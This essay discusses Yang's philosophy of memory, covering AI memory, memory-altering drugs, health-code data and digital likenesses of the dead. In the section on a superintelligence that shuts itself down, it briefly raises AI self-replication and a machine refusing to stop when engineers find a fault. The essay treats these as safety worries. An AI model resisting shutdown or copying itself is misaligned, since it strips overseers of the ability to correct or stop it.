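Whether AI systems have episodic memory depends on the definition. Some agents keep a history of events, which He and colleagues treat as episodic memory. Hoskins describes a commercial service, Personal.AI, that stores a customer's life in "memory blocks", each linked to a time, people, a context and an emotion. Systems like these come close to having episodic memory under Lai and Chen's definition, which doesn't require inner replay.

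Martin and Deutscher's student, who remembers the marks on his palm but not the formula, suggests a serious objection. A model that processes a saved transcript seems to be in the same position, because it has a record of the conversation but the conversation hasn't changed the model itself. One could reply that the database is part of the system, as the hippocampus is part of a person. But the student might make the same reply, since his palm is certainly part of him.

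Yang could add that a log doesn't bring back the feeling of having been there. Nothing in these storage methods shows that it does. This would be a claim about experience, so making a database larger or faster to search wouldn't settle it.

Hoskins argues that generative AI produces a past that nobody experienced, which raises a problem for the idea of reconstruction. A chatbot can describe a childhood holiday in convincing detail by combining patterns from other people's holidays. Calling memory "selective reconstruction" doesn't distinguish this from remembering, unless Yang adds that the reconstruction must start from something that happened to the person who remembers.

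His questions about AI also differ from the ones Stiegler's work suggests. In the interview, Yang asked what machines lack compared with a person who remembers. Following Stiegler's theory, one would instead ask what happens to a user's own memory when an assistant keeps the record and selects which parts to bring up. That question is becoming more pressing as these assistants improve.

In 2026 Yang gave a different reason for caring about AI. He wrote that memory regains its distinctive character once the philosophy of memory moves from the theory of knowledge to the field of AI. He mentioned the mathematician I. J. Good, who thought memory necessary in the design of an ultraintelligent machine, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who regards memory as construction. It is not obvious that AI will free memory from its subordinate role. He and colleagues value long-term memory in AI because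 it improves performance on tasks such as answering questions or understanding video. For an engineer with these aims, memory serves cognition, as it does in Yang's attachment view.

### A superintelligence that shuts itself down

Yang ends the 2026 article by imagining two futures with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the first, the machine pursues its goals without limit and causes a catastrophe, and human memory is left in scattered fragments. In the second, memory has a "dimension of life", and the machine can understand human life and exist alongside it. When its human companion dies, the machine may choose to switch itself off slowly too, fading like a sunset. Yang says the fear caused by forced shutdown would then disappear, but he doesn't say whether he means people's fear or the machine's.

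The only source he cites here is a 2024 paper by Pan, Dai, Fan and colleagues on AI systems that can copy themselves. The paper gives reason to worry that a machine might avoid being switched off, but it doesn't support the idea that a different kind of memory would prevent this.

Yang's 2025 article on the continuum theory of AI describes AI as a new agent and a new "other" rather than an ever better tool, which fits his talk of a machine choosing. *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (Yang, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might solve problems about the nature of existence, but a machine could do that without caring whether anyone lived.

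Yang came closer to making an argument in the interview, where he proposed a "human-machine symbiosis" and drew on Thomas Hobbes's idea of a covenant and John Rawls's theory of justice. But Hobbes thought covenants were only words unless some power could enforce them, and people might have no such power over a superintelligence.

The most natural way to complete Yang's reasoning is to say that memory expresses life, so a machine with the right kind of memory would understand life and therefore want to share it to the end. Each step needs support. Yang ties memory to bodies that sleep, fall ill and dry out, but he doesn't explain how a machine could have that kind of memory. Understanding doesn't guarantee sympathy, since a swindler can understand his victims without caring about them. Even love doesn't normally lead a widow to conclude that she should die with her husband.

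She may even feel that she has to go on living because nobody else remembers him as she does. The same would be true of a machine that had spent fifty years with one person. If it switched itself off, it could destroy the fullest remaining memory of that person, which is close to the loss Yang fears in his first future.

The picture also leaves out the shutdowns that matter most for safety. People may need to stop a dangerous machine against its wishes while its companion is still alive. A machine willing to fade away at the end of a long friendship might still refuse to stop when an engineer finds a fault.

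## What ethical problems does he see in changing, erasing and simulating memory?

Some doctors already use a drug to make painful memories easier to bear. In 2026 Yang distinguished four things that people might do to memory: strengthen the capacity to remember, alter or delete what someone remembers, implant a false memory, and bring back a past one. His examples include medicines, laboratory experiments and films, so some are much closer to reality than others.

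### Four kinds of intervention

Yang's list of ways to strengthen memory includes drugs that doctors prescribe for other conditions, such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for sleep disorders. He also says that replacing the fluid around the brain can rejuvenate an ageing memory, but doesn't mention that the experiment he cites was on mice. He distinguishes ordinary forgetfulness, which becomes measurable in people's twenties, from Alzheimer's disease, in which people lose their past and eventually forget themselves. A drug that helped with both would be a treatment for someone with Alzheimer's and an enhancement for a healthy but forgetful forty-year-old.

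The most precise way to alter a memory's content is optogenetics. Researchers modify an animal so that the brain cells active during one experience become sensitive to light. Later they can switch those cells on with a laser, and the animal behaves as though it remembered the experience. Yang cites Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, which has used this method to trigger and change memories in mice. He also cites an experiment in which researchers disrupted or triggered brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. This let them suppress a mouse's memory of another mouse or make it last longer.

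In discussing implanted memories, Yang relies on the film *Criminal*, in which a convict receives a dead agent's memories. The convict has damaged frontal lobes, and Yang finds a scientific basis for this detail in the case of Phineas Gage, who became unreliable after an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of his brain. Gage's case shows that such damage can change someone's character, but it doesn't support the film's premise that the damage prepares a brain to receive another man's memories.

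Real experiments have been more modest. In 2013 Tonegawa's laboratory reactivated brain cells that had been active when a mouse was in one box, while giving it shocks in a different box. The mouse afterwards froze in fear in the original box, where it had never been shocked. Loftus persuaded some adults, without any equipment, that they had once got lost in a shopping mall.

Yang points out that people may forget something because the information has gone or because they can no longer find it. In the second case, switching on the right cells might bring the memory back, and researchers have shown in animals that this can work without any natural reminder. He adds that scientists have used brain-computer interfaces to confirm the replay of movement memories, but the paper he cites for this is the one about mice remembering other mice.

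### What is wrong with deleting a memory?

Yang thinks people who want to delete memories make two mistaken assumptions. The first is that a memory is a finished object they can retrieve at will. He replies that a memory affects the person who has it, mixing with their feelings and knowledge and supporting their later growth. The second is that a memory is a piece of information for technicians to process. Yang says that storage depends on encoding, so modifying a memory changes how the brain encodes the information, not the information itself.

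He also doubts that people can reliably tell which memories are bad. He mentions *Battle of Memories*, a Chinese film about a man who has his memories of his marriage removed, and *The Entire History of You*, a television drama about a couple whose implants record everything they see. Yang says that in both stories the love was happy at the time and became painful only after circumstances changed. He adds that present pain can lead to later growth.

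These warnings about deletion are reasonable, but one of the main medical techniques doesn't delete memories. It uses propranolol, a drug for heart disease and high blood pressure. A recalled memory can become unstable for a while before the brain stores it again, a process that neuroscientists call reconsolidation. Taking propranolol around that time may weaken the fear that goes with the memory. Yang himself says the drug reduces the bodily response without removing all the content.

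In a 2009 experiment by Merel Kindt and two colleagues, people learned to expect an electric shock when they saw a certain picture of a spider. Those who took propranolol before recalling the link no longer had a fearful startle response to the picture the next day, though they still expected the shock. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

The objection that this treatment handles a memory like a finished object in a drawer doesn't work. The treatment relies on reconsolidation, which is possible only because memories can change when people recall them, so a doctor who uses it has already rejected that view of memory. Yang's point about encoding describes what the drug does quite well, but it gives no reason to avoid the drug.

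Yang's link between memory and feeling matters more. If feeling is part of a memory, a patient who takes a drug that removes the fear but leaves the facts has a different memory, even though she could give the same testimony in court. In Yang's terms, the drug has turned a wet memory into a dry one, as time often does.

Whether that is a loss depends on the feeling. A passenger who survived a crash and now panics whenever a car brakes learns nothing from the panic, which may stop her from growing by keeping her at home. But if a driver killed a cyclist while looking at his phone, and the drug also dulled his remorse, he would lose something he ought to feel.

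According to abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, a 2025 review covered 133 key publications on the ethics of modifying memory, and the first of its six main themes was self and identity. Another 2025 article disputes the claim that people have a moral obligation to preserve traumatic memories. Yang makes only the weaker claim that the case for deleting bad memories isn't absolute.

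Like Yang, Alonso Fernández (2020) rejects the idea that memory is a storehouse, but he is much less worried about memory enhancement. *Memory, Neuroscience and Memory Enhancement* argues that people construct their memories by making meaningful summaries, and that they treat the effects of a drug or device in the same creative way. He therefore concludes that most enhancement technologies are much less troubling than they seem.

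This is awkward for Yang, because memory's ties to the rest of life could make it resilient as well as vulnerable. A woman whose fear has faded still knows what happened and can decide what it means to her. But if she has forgotten her whole marriage, she has nothing to summarize, and the photographs will puzzle her. Alonso Fernández's argument is also less reassuring about false memories, because someone can fit an implanted memory smoothly into their life story and still be wrong about what happened.

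### Incomplete autonomy and incomplete identity

Yang thinks one ethical problem with these technologies is that they lead to a new form of incomplete autonomy, which he wrote about in 2022. He recalled this conclusion in 2026 but didn't repeat his reasoning.

People have never had complete autonomy over memory, since nobody can decide to forget an insult or to remember a name. A soldier with flashbacks has even less control than most people, and a treatment that stopped the flashbacks would give him more. Yang reports the neuroscientist Eric Kandel's view that mastering one's memory includes erasing unwanted memories as well as keeping wanted ones. By that standard, some memory enhancement increases autonomy.

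The word "new" in Yang's conclusion allows for this, since it may imply that ordinary autonomy was already incomplete. He would then need to say what enhancement adds. It might add a new dependence on other people, since someone whose memory relies on an implant needs the manufacturer to stay in business. Erasure creates a different problem, because a person who no longer knows what memory she gave up can't properly reconsider the decision.

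Yang explains incomplete identity more fully in the abstract of his 2025 article. He contrasts the natural body with a "technological body", which a person acquires by using a brain-computer interface. He says people generally regard an identity as complete when it is based on the natural body's cognitive memory. He calls an identity incomplete when the technological body's motor memory (memory for movement) shapes it.

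Suppose a paralysed man learns to move a robotic arm through an implant. On Yang's account, he perceives that his own arm is useless and that the robotic one is useful. He gains motor memory by training with the device and procedural memory by using it. These perceptions and memories let him identify with the new arm, while his original memory of his body is reconstructed. "Identity" here means what someone recognises as their own, so even if the man never felt that the arm belonged to him, he would still be the same person he was before the implant.

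The contrast combines two differences, one between kinds of memory and one between kinds of body. Natural bodies also have motor memory, and a pianist may recognise herself more in what her hands can do than in any fact she remembers. A stroke patient may train for months to use his own hand again, like the man with the robotic arm, but no part of his body is technological. If trained movement makes an identity incomplete, everyone who has learned to walk has an incomplete identity. The reason could instead be the machine, but then motor memory doesn't explain the incompleteness.

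Yang had cast doubt on complete identity a year earlier. In *Brain computer interface, life form, and identity*, Yang (2024) says that brain-computer interfaces interrupt a person's identity, but that this seems so worrying because modern people assume life is continuous. Mythological thinking treats interruption as an authentic part of life, and he thinks this view can ease the worry. He still holds that the technology damages the wholeness of life, though he credits it with continuing the body's functions through training.

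These claims are hard to reconcile. If interruptions are a normal part of life, it is unclear what wholeness the device damages. Yang could say that some interruptions are worse than others, which is surely true, since sleep ends by itself but a broken implant needs an engineer to fix it. But he would then need a way to compare interruptions, which a division into "complete" and "incomplete" doesn't provide.

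### Health codes and the ethics of forgetting

Yang's recommendations in his 2020 article on an ethics of forgetting aren't clear from its title, but the public argument about China's health codes shows why someone might want such an ethics.

According to Zhao's *China's Health Code* (2022), Hangzhou and Shenzhen had introduced apps that gave residents a coloured code by mid-February 2020. With some local variations, green let people move around, yellow meant seven days' quarantine at home and red meant fourteen. People declared their identity numbers, addresses, health and contacts, and the system added transport and payment data, according to the newspaper 珠江时报 (*Pearl River Times*, 2020). In May 2020, Hangzhou's health commission suggested adding medical records and lifestyle information, and ranking residents by a personal health index. The plan immediately caused controversy, and people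 began to ask whether the authorities should keep or destroy the data after the epidemic.

China began winding down its health codes in December 2022. Jin (2022) reported in *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code* that Zheng Lei, a professor of public affairs at Yang's university, wanted the authorities to destroy, seal or fully anonymise test results and records of where people had been.

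Someone can object to erasing people's memories and still consistently favour deleting this kind of data, since a city's record that a woman ate at a certain restaurant in March does nothing for her growth. But deletion can also remove evidence of abuse. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom were trying to recover frozen savings, and such abuses would be hard to prove without records. An ethics of forgetting therefore has to specify who should forget. If the authorities sealed the data so that only a court could open it, they would protect residents' privacy without shielding officials from scrutiny.

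### Talking likenesses of the dead

Yang (2024), in *Digital Resurrection*, describes a talking likeness of a dead person as a special form of digital memory. According to the abstract, he accepts that software can reproduce the person's voice and way of speaking. One system he mentions, OpenAI's Voice Engine, needs only a 15-second recording to imitate a voice. But he denies that such a likeness can bring back the person's lived experience.

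The widow might ask such a likeness of her husband about their honeymoon, and it might reply that the sea was cold. The software has never been in the sea, and the sentence may come from his old messages or from what people usually write about honeymoons. Yang says that in cases like this, the software produces language without understanding it. He cites John Searle, who imagined a man in a room who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it perfectly by following rules for manipulating the symbols.

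Yang adds that the likeness can't generate new meaning, whereas her husband might have come to see an old quarrel differently. Non-verbal communication is also one-way, because she can see the likeness smile but it can't see her cry.

That last problem depends on the equipment, since a system with a camera can detect tears and change its expression. Philosophers also still dispute Searle's argument. The point about experience is stronger, because the man who swam in the cold sea would still be dead even if the likeness understood every word.

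Yang thinks images can recreate a person as a whole, but that the living can't fulfil a moral responsibility to a person recreated this way. For example, a widow might apologise to an image of her husband for something she did, and the software might produce words of forgiveness, but that would not mean her husband had forgiven her.

Yang distinguishes three kinds of digital resurrection. He treats recreating oneself as a form of enhancement, recreating another person as remembrance, and recreating a loved one as mourning. This resembles a division in Ricoeur's *Memory, History, Forgetting*, which Yang cites. Ricoeur held that people attribute memories to themselves, to those close to them and to others.

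Yang calls the relations among the departed, the self and the other ambivalent, and a single likeness of a dead person can involve all three. A dying man might record himself to live on, while his widow would use the likeness to mourn him and a great-grandchild would use it to learn about an ancestor. These purposes can conflict, for example if he wanted the likeness to keep talking for ever but his widow needs it to stop.

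Yang asks who is ethically responsible for the data, but his abstract doesn't answer the question. Legal experts have answered part of it. In April 2024 the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* reported their view that a company may be liable if it recreates someone who didn't give permission while alive and whose family hasn't given it either, and that serious cases may be criminal. In *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, Huang calls for stronger data protection and ethical supervision. The family's consent doesn't cover everyone affected, since a person's messages may also contain friends' secrets.

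In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang makes a Confucian case for simulating the dead. In ancient Chinese sacrifices, a living person called a personator played the part of the dead. Families later used a tablet instead, and then a portrait. Wang thinks that digital likenesses could come next, and that within a ritual they could help people express grief and respect. But he warns that depending on a likeness would upset the balance between expressing grief fully and restraining it, and that treating the likeness as a replacement would be disrespectful to the dead.

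Wang's comparison addresses much of Yang's complaint. A personator didn't need the dead man's experiences, because he was playing a part, and he stopped playing it when the ritual ended. A phone app has no such ending, and a company that charges a monthly fee for it has a reason not to add one.

Even if the widow never mistakes the software for her husband, it may change what she remembers of him. A photograph shows her something that happened, but the software produces plausible sentences in his voice that he never said. After a few years of talking to it, she may no longer know which jokes he told and which the software made up.
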